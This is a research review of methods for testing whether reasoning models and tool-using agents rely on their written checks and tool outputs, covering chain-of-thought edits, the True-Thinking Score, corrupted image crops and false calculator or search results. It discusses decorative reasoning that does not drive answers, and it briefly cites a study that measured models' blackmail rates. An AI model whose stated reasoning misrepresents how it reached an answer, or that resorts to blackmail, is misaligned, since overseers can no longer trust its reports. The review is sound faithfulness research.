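
For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning off and started an imitation of it in the visible reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* states that prefilling was unavailable with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying. The "reasoning" results for these models therefore do not come from edits to their actual reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that the imitation is not equivalent to it.

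Researchers can make true edits to the reasoning of many open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of four such models and warned each one that this might have happened. Detection was generally only modestly above chance. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. Without a warning, the models never commented on the changes.

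Models told that a single step was missing or reworded identified it in only a few percent of cases, but they located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell below chance. The researchers also found that models were not significantly better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, although the instructions for the two conditions differed. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) likewise found that models were not consistently better at detecting their own text.

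Explicit recognition is therefore unlikely to explain why these open models give the same answer after an experimenter deletes or rewords a step. It is harder to rule out for the strongest closed models, to which experimenters have less access.

| Models | Access to the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | An experimenter can edit it directly |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | The study could only imitate it in the visible reply |
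| Claude 4.6 and later | The API also refuses a prefilled visible reply |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | It is encrypted, and the API checks that the text before it is unchanged |

The third row is based on a software vendor's notice, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, which describes the check as a way to prevent people from training other models on Claude's reasoning without permission. The same check applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

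If the earlier text has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the affected reasoning and continue. An edited run can then lose reasoning that the reference run keeps, and the experimenter may mistake the loss for an effect of the edit. The API's response lists the removed blocks, so the experimenter can check for this. The rule does not seem to prevent someone from returning a false output for a new tool call, because no reasoning depends on that output yet.

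According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models dropped the reasoning from previous turns, while Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 or higher keep it. With the older models, an experimenter who works from a saved transcript could therefore edit reasoning that the model would never have seen again.

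## Verification steps scored as decorative

A model can write a correct check and then answer as if the check were not there. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (revised 2026), Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no influence on the answer. They report that such steps make up a large share of current models' written reasoning. They measure influence with the True-Thinking Score, which combines tests of necessity and sufficiency.

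### Four forced answers for one step

Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence of a trace as a step. They stop the trace after the step and force an answer with the cue "The final result is". They do this four times, with the step intact or altered and with the earlier steps intact or altered. Each time, they measure the probability of y*, the answer, correct or not, that the model gives when forced after the complete trace.

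Let P(c, x) be that probability. Here c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and x does the same for the step under test:

necessity = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)

sufficiency = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Both differences are average treatment effects on the probability of y*. The score averages them because a step can matter in either way, and it takes absolute values because a model that follows a wrong step has still used it. The score runs from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.005 or less as a sign of a decorative step, which means the two absolute effects add up to at most one percentage point.

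The table gives invented probabilities of the answer 284 for three models that write the same check in the seats example.

| Model | Earlier steps intact: check intact, altered | Earlier steps altered: check intact, altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the check | 99.0%, 97.0% | 40.0%, 4.0% | 0.19 |
| Follows the earlier errors | 99.0%, 98.8% | 5.0%, 4.4% | 0.004 |
| Solves the problem from the question | 99.0%, 98.8% | 98.5%, 97.9% | 0.004 |

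For the first model, necessity is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.36, which average 0.19. The other two get the same low score, one because it ignores a correct check and answers wrongly, and the other because it doesn't need the check. Publishing the four probabilities next to the score would distinguish these cases.

### Scores in current models

On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than the Nemotron model despite being about eight times its size. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Sorting the low-scoring steps by keywords such as "check" and "therefore" showed that most were calculations, but some were verification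 steps.

The paper gives an example of a model that ignores a correct self-check after altered steps. In a counterpart example, the model follows the check and answers correctly. The two examples show that both outcomes occur, but not how common either is.

In another example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", recomputes the value with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence in this check scored below 0.005. These scores are harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the recalculation, or it may have been able to work out 4.14 without it.

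### Removing and steering low-scoring steps

The best evidence for the score is an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps of Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH by score, removed a growing share of them and prompted the model with the rest. Removing up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, preserved most of the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first.

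The paper also reports training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which the lowest-scoring half had been removed. The model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but by these figures the reduction is one third.

The contrast between removing low-scoring and high-scoring steps is good evidence that the score ranks steps by something that matters, but weaker evidence that the low-scoring steps had no influence. A step that states the answer tends to score high, because altering its number changes what the model can copy. Removing high-scoring steps first therefore deletes the stated answer early, while removing low-scoring steps first leaves it in place. In a similar test, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) guard against this by always masking the step that gives the final answer (*Learning to Reason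 Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*).

The other experiment changes the model's activations instead of its text. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction by taking the average activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracting the average for steps that scored zero. Adding this direction to a step's activations should make the model use the step more. They tried it on correct checks whose sentences all scored below 0.005, in traces where the model had followed earlier errors to a wrong answer. At the layer where this worked best, the model now gave the right answer in about 51% of cases.

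All of these cases started with a wrong answer, so any disturbance could only raise accuracy. In a related test, researchers picked cases in which an altered step had made a correct answer wrong, and steered the model away from that step. This restored the correct answer in 35% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the problems, but random vectors of the same length restored it in 21% to 77%. The 51% needs the same comparison with random vectors before it can count as evidence that the model started to use its checks.

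The reverse test, on problems the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, is more convincing. Steering the model towards that step made the answer wrong in 14% to 60% of cases, compared with 2% to 22% for random vectors, and the steering direction had a larger effect than random vectors for every model and set of problems. Whether a model uses a step therefore seems to depend partly on something in its activations that researchers can change. This supports the claim that models leave some steps unused, but it doesn't show that every low-scoring step is unused.

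### Checks that take effect later

The score comes from forcing an answer right after each step, so it leaves out any effect the step has through later text. Resampling in *Thought Anchors* showed that sentence 13 of the base-16 problem was important, but the sentence would score close to zero on this measure. Forced answers at that point are always wrong, so altering the sentence can't make the right answer any less likely.

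One of the low-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues publish has a similar problem. A model calculates that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, then decides to verify this another way. In the next step, it multiplies the two percentages and gets 0.1. This step scored low, but it doesn't complete the check, because the model still has to multiply 0.1 by 80. An error in the earlier result would have shown up only after that multiplication.

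Splitting a check into sentences also lowers the measured effect of its last sentence. The sufficiency test alters all the earlier text, including the first sentences of the check itself. A closing sentence such as "so that is 8 again" then has to outweigh an altered version of the calculation it summarizes. Scoring the whole check as one step would avoid both problems. Letting the model continue from each of the four versions, instead of forcing an answer, would also capture the delayed effects but take far more computation.

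### What changing the numbers does

Zhao and colleagues alter a step by adding a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to each number in it. In the seats example, the first two steps might become "15 × 21 = 324" and "319 − 40 = 286, so people can use 283 seats". The arithmetic is now wrong and the steps contradict each other. A model would rarely write this, so the sufficiency term measures how it answers from garbled, off-policy text. The model might disregard the whole trace and start again from the question, in which case even a good check would score near zero. A single error carried through consistently, such as 332 seats and then 294 usable ones, is closer to what a check is meant to catch.

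The size of the change varies too. Adding 2 to 419,430 barely changes the number, while adding 2 to the exponent in sin² x gives sin⁴ x.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers delete the step under test if it contains no numbers. Its score therefore depends on whether the step is present, while the score of a calculation depends on whether its figures are right. In the earlier steps, however, they change only numbers, so sentences without numbers stay as they were.

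In the paper's main example of a decorative check, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then repeats the derivation as a check. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by about 6 × 10⁻¹² with the earlier steps intact and by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with them altered. But neither "cot x" nor the expression just before it, cos x / sin x, contains a number, so both stay in the text in all four runs and the model can copy the answer every time. The check may well be decorative, but this test could not have detected an effect if the check had one.

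Deleting steps one at a time also produces low scores in long traces. Let Pᵢ be the forced-answer probability of y* after step i. For a step without numbers, the necessity term is Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁. If none of the n steps contains a number, these terms add up to:

Σ (Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁) = Pₙ − P₀ ≤ 1

Suppose 200 such steps raise the probability steadily from 0% to 100%, so each has a necessity term of 0.005. The earlier text contains no numbers to alter, so the sufficiency term is also 0.005, and so is each step's score. All 200 steps would count as decorative, although together they supply the whole answer. This is an extreme case, since real mathematical traces are full of numbers, but it shows that the share of low scores depends partly on how finely the experimenter divides the trace.

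Altering numbers can't explain all the low scores. For commonsense questions, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the steps instead, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where people buy magazines. Most steps still scored low, and a few scored high.

### Settled answers and repeated information

Saturation also leads to low scores, and it is common on easy questions. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues' probe had at least 90% confidence in the final answer throughout. No step in such a trace can raise the probe's confidence by more than 10 percentage points.

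A later check can still be useful when the probe's confidence is high. In one example, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. In another example, about a term from history, the model went through all four options three times and the probe's confidence did not change.

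*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tests steps of this second kind. It selects steps at which the model's internal probability of the correct answer hardly changes and calls them "confabulated", a term meant only as a description. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. This contrast is good evidence that the answers didn't need the selected text. But replacing a working check would also barely change accuracy whenever the check confirms an answer that is already right.

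Repeated information can hide a step's influence as well. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, edited single steps in mathematical traces from five models and kept the rest of each trace. They used four edits:

- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...".
- They had another model paraphrase it.
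- They replaced its activations with an average taken from ten unrelated places.

The four edits gave highly correlated results, and in the vast majority of cases none of them meaningfully affected whether the model could answer correctly. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Part of the correlation may come from steps where no edit changes the outcome. Still, if deleting a step has no more effect than rewording it, the deletion can't show whether the step's content mattered.

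Deleting many steps gave a different result. For each trace, Nikankin and colleagues first found the shortest prefix from which the model could reliably answer, which contained 34% to 64% of the steps on average. They then tried deleting its steps in random order, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably probable under the model. Between 22% and 33% of the prefix remained, and no more could be deleted under these conditions. Some of the remaining steps would probably have seemed unimportant if the researchers had deleted them one at a time from the full trace.

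Suppose two passages in a trace both supply the figure 284, and the model answers correctly 96% of the time with both, 95% with only one and 40% with neither. Deleting one passage lowers accuracy by 1 point, but deleting both lowers it by 56. Averaging each passage's effect over the two orders of deletion gives fairer credit. Deleting a passage lowers accuracy by 1 point if it goes first and by 55 if it goes second, so each passage gets 28 points. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory.

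Redundancy also makes the pruning result of Zhao and colleagues less surprising. If most of a prefix can be removed even in random order, keeping accuracy after removing half of the steps doesn't require a score that finds the useless ones. A comparison with random removal would show how much the score adds. Random removal would probably do worse than the procedure of Nikankin and colleagues, who put back every step whose deletion did harm.

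The True-Thinking Score addresses one form of redundancy, because its sufficiency term damages the copies of a result in earlier steps. This seems to help. When Zhao and colleagues derived their steering direction from both terms instead of necessity alone, it flipped 38% of answers in one test, up from 10%, and 63% in the other, up from 42%.

Nikankin and colleagues discarded everything after the sufficient prefix and gave verification as an example of what this removes, so their results can't settle whether late checks matter. Some earlier checks were important. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the model needed a step that confirmed a value lay inside the permitted interval, but not the sentence "But we must check: Did we compute correctly?"

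### Unlearning a step instead of editing it

Li, Bai and colleagues argue that text edits make a step's influence hard to measure in two ways. If the model rewrites what follows, it may compensate for the edit. Later text that is left in place may still contain the information the edit removed. Their alternative, interventional step credit, changes the model instead of the text.

In the seats example, the researchers would stop the trace before the check and have the model answer, which gives 284. They would then train a copy of the model until it is less likely to write the check at that point, with a penalty that keeps its other predictions close to the original. The credit is the resulting change in confidence in 284:

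credit = |ℓ(original model) − ℓ(retrained copy)|

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, given the same prefix. The idea is that a model partly works out its next step before writing it, and that the training suppresses this hidden work.

The method has better controls than most text edits. The researchers sampled new answers from both models and subtracted the original model's natural flip rate. Unlearning high-credit steps changed many more answers than unlearning low-credit ones. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar for both groups, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference. More local damage could still contribute, because training a model not to write "322 − 38 = 284" may also make it worse at subtracting those numbers, and unrelated problems would not reveal that.

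The credit has a more basic limitation for verification steps, because neither model receives the check as input. If the prefix contained the wrong answer 294, a useful check would lead the model to replace it with 284. The credit would measure only how much unlearning the check changed the model's confidence in 294. Like the True-Thinking Score, it does not measure the effect a check has through the text that follows.

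Li, Bai and colleagues mainly use the credit to train models to write less. They compared it with the number-changing method of Zhao and colleagues in otherwise identical training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was similar, but the model trained with the unlearning credit wrote shorter responses. This makes the unlearning credit the better training signal, but not necessarily the better measure of influence.

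In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens across six mathematics benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. In one published example, the trained model solves a geometry problem in 162 tokens without checking its answer, while a model trained with a rival method writes 401 tokens, second-guesses itself and reaches the same result. Models can evidently omit much of this kind of text without losing accuracy on such problems. But training also changed how the models reason, so the result is not evidence that the original model ignored its checks.

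## Corrupted tool outputs in image-zooming agents

An outside program produces a tool's output, so experimenters can replace that output without altering the model's own text. They have tried this most thoroughly with multimodal models, which take images as well as text and can zoom in on part of an image before answering. The model gives the coordinates of a region, and the software crops the image to that region, enlarges the crop and adds it to the trace.

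Many of these calls look like checks. In one published run, a model called DeepEyes has to identify a glove's material. It reasons that rubber is likely and zooms in "to confirm its material". The experimenters return an image of random noise. DeepEyes writes that the glove is indeed flexible, blue and smooth, and answers rubber.

The run comes from *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, in which Wang and colleagues tested how much the crops contribute to six open models' answers.

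### Three paths from the image to the answer

The model can reach an answer by three paths. It can answer directly from the original image and the question. It can also answer through the crop, when the zoom call selects a region whose detail changes the answer. On the third path, which Wang and colleagues call an action-induced shortcut, the call affects the answer regardless of what the crop shows.

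They intervened at three levels:

- **Policy:** They replaced the model's instructions with ones that don't mention the tool and compared accuracy with and without it.
- **Trajectory:** Whenever the model asked for a crop, they returned one of the same shape from a random place in the image.
- **Step:** They kept the trace fixed up to a single call, swapped only the crop that came back, and measured the model's immediate preference among the answer options.

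The policy comparison combines all three paths, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model used what it saw.

In the trajectory test, the researchers let the model react to the false crops, which measures the total effect of corruption. They had considered replaying the original traces with different images in them, but the model had written each later thought after seeing the true crops, so the old text would have leaked their content.

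### What happens when every crop is wrong

The table gives results on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about fine visual detail. Each run allows up to 12 calls.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | With true crops | With random crops | Runs reaching the call limit with random crops | Calls per question, true and random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | 1.0, 1.0 |
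| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 1.1, 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 1.1, 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 2.1, 9.1 |

Random crops hardly changed DeepEyes's accuracy, although the model called the tool about once per question. This is evidence that DeepEyes doesn't need its crops. Thyme's accuracy was also stable, but this isn't evidence of the same thing, because Thyme called the tool on at most about one question in ten, so corrupting the output could barely have affected its score.

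Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points when its tool outputs were corrupted. Two further runs with different random seeds gave 22.5% and 24.6%, so the size of the drop is not due to chance. The tool had raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, so the drop does not show that the crops contributed 64 points.

Much of the drop occurred because Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often detected that the crop didn't match their request and tried again until they had used up their calls. A run that ends this way without an answer counts as wrong. However, at least 8.4% of Mini-o3's runs reached the call limit and still answered correctly, since only 15.2% stopped before the limit but 23.6% were correct.

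### Separating missing answers from missing evidence

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues told each model that reached the limit to answer without making more calls. Accuracy rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. Missing answers therefore explain about 70% of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B but only about 20% for Mini-o3.

The researchers say the rest of the drop is consistent with the loss of useful visual evidence, and add that other reactions may contribute. Their policy comparison suggests that these other reactions matter more. If the random crops had only withheld evidence, the models should have done about as well as they did without the tool. Instead, forced accuracy was lower than without the tool by 45.7 points for Mini-o3 and 11.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The false crops, the long series of failed calls or the demand for an answer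 must have lowered accuracy further.

This comparison is imperfect because the runs without the tool used different instructions, and a model may extract less information from the original image when a crop is due to follow. A better baseline would keep the instructions and the tool, but the tool would return a message that no image is available.

The effect also depends on the type of corruption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 28.8% with random noise, but 61.8% with plain black images. With black images, it reached the call limit in only 26.2% of runs. In one published example, it apologised for a technical problem with the image and answered from the original. A black image is easier to recognise as a tool failure than a random crop, which looks like a near miss worth another try. However, Mini-o3 did worst with black images, at 13.6%, so no single type of corruption is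 the mildest for every model.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The step-level test avoids repeated calls by stopping after a single crop. Wang and colleagues add the marker that opens the final answer and read the probabilities of the option letters, rescaled to add up to 100%. From these they calculate a gap:

g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

The gap ranges from −1 to 1. They measure it before the call, after the call with the true crop, and after the same call with a random crop, averaging over three random crops. The difference between the last two is the Visual Evidence Gain (VEG):

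VEG = (g with true crop − g before) − (g with random crop − g before) = g with true crop − g with random crop

For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 with the true crop and 0.359 with an irrelevant one, for a VEG of 0.053. So about 87% of the apparent benefit of zooming in remained when the crop showed the wrong part of the image. An experimenter who compared only the answers before and after the call would have credited the full 0.412 to the tool. *TACO*, a 2026 method for training tool use, makes this kind of comparison, and its description states that the difference also includes the reasoning that the image triggers.

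Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.359 to the call itself. Part of it could instead come from the reading before the call, when the answer marker interrupts a model about to request a crop. The interruption would lower the first reading and inflate both increases. VEG is unaffected because the first reading cancels out, but the estimated size of the shortcut is less certain.

The averages also don't show how much VEG varied between calls. In DeepEyes, 81% of calls had a VEG within 0.01 of zero, while 13% had one larger than 0.1 in either direction. The researchers call the model "structurally inactive", which fits most of its calls but not all. Mini-o3's average was similar, at 0.063, but 34% of its calls had a VEG larger than 0.1. Its crops mattered much more often, but the average doesn't show this because some of them led the model away from the correct answer.

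### Calls made after the answer is settled

A low VEG can mean that the model ignored the crop or that it had little room to improve. Wang and colleagues label a tool call saturated if the gap before it is already above 0.95. The true crop can then raise the gap by less than 0.05.

By this definition, 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were saturated, compared with 37% of DeepEyes's and 21% of Mini-o3's. Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG was about zero for saturated calls and 0.55 for the others. Its overall average of 0.198 is almost exactly what this mix would produce (0.36 × 0.55 = 0.198). The model used its crops heavily when it needed them, although most of its calls were unnecessary.

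Saturation limits the benefit of the true crop, but VEG can still be large. If a random crop lowered a gap of 0.97 to 0.40 and the true crop left it unchanged, VEG would be 0.57. The values near zero show that irrelevant crops rarely reduced the model's confidence in a correct answer it had settled on. They don't show that the model would have ignored a crop that contradicted its answer, which is what matters if it made the call to check that answer. The gap is also defined relative to the correct option, so a model that is almost certain of a wrong answer has a gap near −1 and counts as unsaturated.

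The researchers use these measurements to classify whole runs. A run is "calling without looking" if the model was saturated before its first call or if every crop had a VEG below 0.01. It is "looking without planning" if the model kept calling after saturation or reached the limit. Other runs with calls are "calibrated". On V*, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs were "calling without looking" and 20.9% were calibrated. The calibrated runs accounted for all the accuracy the model gained from the tool.

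The shares depend somewhat on the threshold, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 increases Mini-o3's calibrated share from 33.0% to 52.4%. A bigger problem is that the sorting method itself partly produces the concentration of gains. A run counts as calibrated only if the model wasn't already sure of the correct option and a crop then moved it towards that option. Those are the runs in which a tool is most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The result is good evidence that many calls were unnecessary, but weak evidence that the sorting identifies a separate skill.

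### A random crop still contradicts the request

The random crop has the right shape and comes from the right image, but it doesn't show the region the model selected. If the model has just written that it will zoom in on the glove and then receives a crop of a shop window, it lacks the detail of the glove and also has evidence that the tool is unreliable. VEG combines these two effects. A large random crop may also overlap the requested region, which would make VEG too low.

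Two other replacements would separate these effects. The software could shrink the requested crop to its resolution in the original view and enlarge it again, so that the output still matches the call but adds no new detail. Or the experimenter could edit the region so that the glove looks like leather, and see whether the answer changes to leather.

The experiment also needs a sham edit that returns the true image. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) included one in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, a study of an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent retrieves frames and answers from a vision model's descriptions of them. When the researchers destroyed the content of the frames, the answer changed in 63.9% of replays. But it also changed in 34.6% of replays with intact frames, because the vision model described them differently each time. Destroying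 the frames therefore accounts for 29.3 percentage points, less than half of the 63.9%.

They destroyed frames by scrambling their Fourier phases, which keeps the overall strength of coarse and fine patterns but breaks up the shapes. They acknowledge that some cues may survive and that the scrambling may introduce artefacts.

Their results are reliable as an average but not for single questions. With three replays per condition, at the average rates of change, the difference for one question has a standard deviation of 39 points, which is larger than the effect.

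### Deleting one search result

Search agents allow a simpler edit, because the experimenter can remove one document from the search results. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 1,000 questions that require several facts. The model could run up to four searches per question and saw at most ten new passages after each search. The researchers made 23,322 deletions, removing one passage at a time and replaying the run from that point.

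In their example, the agent must find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle but not her party. That passage alone can't answer the question, but the agent needs the name for its next search. The researchers call such passages bridge evidence. They score each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They report that 35.7% of passages helped the agent although they were useless on their own.

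The averages make that figure doubtful. The median deletion changed none of the three measures. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the next search and the answer, whose score rose by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the number of turns changed in the expected direction, rising by 0.13. If answers had been scored only as right or wrong, the reported spread would mean that about 7% of deletions made a right answer wrong and about 10% made a wrong answer right.

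Random variation between replays would produce changes in both directions. The study reports no replays with all the passages left in place, so it is unclear how much of the 35.7% is noise. The researchers set the temperature to zero but acknowledge that some random variation remains.

Noise would also affect the paper's main finding, that a passage's usefulness on its own is almost unrelated to the effect of deleting it (rank correlation −0.026), because noise in a score weakens its correlations. Bridge evidence is plausible, and the Lingle example shows how it can work, but the study doesn't establish how common it is.

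### Calls that confirm more than they repair

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* asks whether tools let agents solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to process images or do calculations. They compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model trained on similar data without tool calls.

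Of the problems that Thyme solved with tools, 96.0% were also solved by at least one of these two references. For DeepEyesV2, the share was 93.2%. Counting a problem when either reference solves it raises the overlap. Based on the paper's figures for each benchmark, DeepEyesV2 without tools solved about 85% of the problems it solved with them.

The next table compares the agent's answers with and without tools, using only the questions on which it called a tool.

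| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Most calls came on questions that the agent could answer anyway. The questions it got wrong without tools are more relevant for judging whether the calls work as checks. DeepEyesV2 got 24% of these right with tools, but it also got wrong 15% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. The researchers report that overall accuracy varied by at most 1.3 points between repeated runs, but the share of individual answers that change between identical runs could be much higher.

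Guo and colleagues also edited the finished traces, either emptying the tool results but keeping the calls, or removing the calls but keeping the results. DeepEyesV2 scored 83.8% on V* with empty results, compared with 82.2% normally, so it evidently didn't need the results on V*. On the wider set of real-world images, emptying the results left 90.0% of its outcomes unchanged, while removing the calls left 82.8% unchanged. However, a result with no call before it is an unusual input, and that alone may disrupt the model.

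For Thyme, they conclude that the result matters more than the call, but the chart questions show that the evidence for this is weak. Thyme called a tool on only 16 of roughly 7,500 chart questions, yet outcomes differed on about 4% of the questions (around 300) after either edit. Nearly all of those differences must have a cause other than the missing calls or results, most likely variation between runs.

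### False outputs that fit the call

The most direct test of whether an agent relies on a tool is to give it a believable but wrong result, and none of these edits does that. The wrong result should have the usual format, fit the request and point to a particular wrong answer. It should stay the same if the agent repeats the call, and the comparison run should return the true result through the same software.

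For code execution, the experimenter can change one input and run the altered program without showing the model the change. In the seats example, the model calls print(14*23 - 38), but the software runs 14*24 − 38 and returns 298. If the answer changes to 298, the model has followed the tool. *Breaking the Chain* makes a similar edit to a written record of a program's variables. In its worked example, a function doubles y, and the experimenters change y from 4 to 7. A model that relies on the record should now answer 14 instead of 8.

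Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full design in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They shifted a calculator's results by about 10% and returned the same false value whenever the agent repeated an expression. They also included the baseline missing from the zooming experiments, a condition in which the tool returned no evidence but the instructions and the rest of the loop stayed the same. On 100 school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 83% with true results, 52% with none and 14% with false ones. It scored 38 points lower with false results than with none, so it was evidently relying on the false values.

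The calculator was not entirely consistent. If the shift is upward, an agent that enters 14 × 23 − 38 directly gets about 312, while one that works in two steps gets 354 for the product and then about 348 after subtracting 38. An agent that tries both routes could notice the conflict. Changing one input throughout the program would avoid this, although a model could still find the error by working out the product itself.

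Altering the call and letting the tool respond normally can also produce a coherent false result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) puts one valid but wrong argument into an agent's first call. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs of runs, only the altered run was wrong, and in 47 only the unaltered run was, which gives some idea of the background noise. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

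For search, the false passage should differ from a true one only in the fact that matters. *EchoSpec* (2026) has a model write a short claim that states the answer, then replaces the answer with a plausible alternative throughout the title and text. The comparison condition adds the same number of copies of the true claim. To test the match, *EchoSpec* trains a simple classifier to tell true claims from false ones by word frequency. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so word frequencies only weakly distinguished the two.

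Zhang and colleagues instead used real passages on the wrong subject. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score on questions that need several facts. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 100.

| What the search returns | F1 |
|---|---|
| True results | 44.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Unhelpful passages on related topics | 9.5 |
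| Shuffled passages | 4.7 |
| One misleading result, then true ones | 39.1 |

The agent mostly recovered from a single misleading result but not from a tool that was always wrong. In the second case, however, the call limit is again a problem, because agents may run out of steps before they answer. With shuffled passages, GPT-4o's score fell from 65.8 to 2.8, and it used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps. On a fact-checking task, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 11.0%, well below chance for three labels, so many of those runs probably ended without a usable verdict. Forcing an answer at the limit would separate the points lost to false evidence from those lost to running out of steps.

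Errors that tools make in normal use seem to do less damage. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents had to answer before and after each tool call. When the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the second answer was wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Comparing this with the rate after correct outputs would show how much of it is due to the tool's error.

An agent may also doubt a false output without acting on it. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a faulty calculator and found that they could often identify a wrong result when asked to accept or reject it, even when they couldn't produce the right answer. Experimenters therefore need to record both the agent's answer and what it does after the false output. *CodeV* (2025) does this for image tools by tracking how the reasoning and later calls change when the returned images are masked, replaced with noise or removed.

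## Controls for testing a verification step

Every experiment on edited traces compares the edited runs with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which explanations the experiment can rule out. The table compares the main cases.

| Test | Edit | Readout | Baseline | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues, early answering | Cut after each sentence | Forced answer | Answer after the full trace | The model did the missing work silently |
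| Lanham and colleagues, adding mistakes | Another model's error, later text removed | Answer after the model resumes | Original answer, one run | The model repaired the error, or the answer changed by chance |
| Bogdan and colleagues | New sentence sampled from the model | Answers from 100 continuations | Continuations that keep the sentence | The model would have done the same work later |
| Macar and colleagues | Inserted sentences from four sources | Rates of blackmail and whistleblowing | Similar sentences from another source | The sentences also differed in content and position |
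| von Recum and colleagues | Seven kinds of disruption | Accuracy over eight continuations | A correct step from another model | Restarting caused some of the failures |
| *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* | Argument against the model's usual choice | Final choice | Argument for the usual choice | The model had a strong preference to begin with |
| Zhao and colleagues | Small changes to numbers | Probability of a forced answer | The unaltered step | The step takes effect through later text |
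| Wang and colleagues | Random image crop | Probabilities of the options | The true crop | The crop contradicted the model's request |
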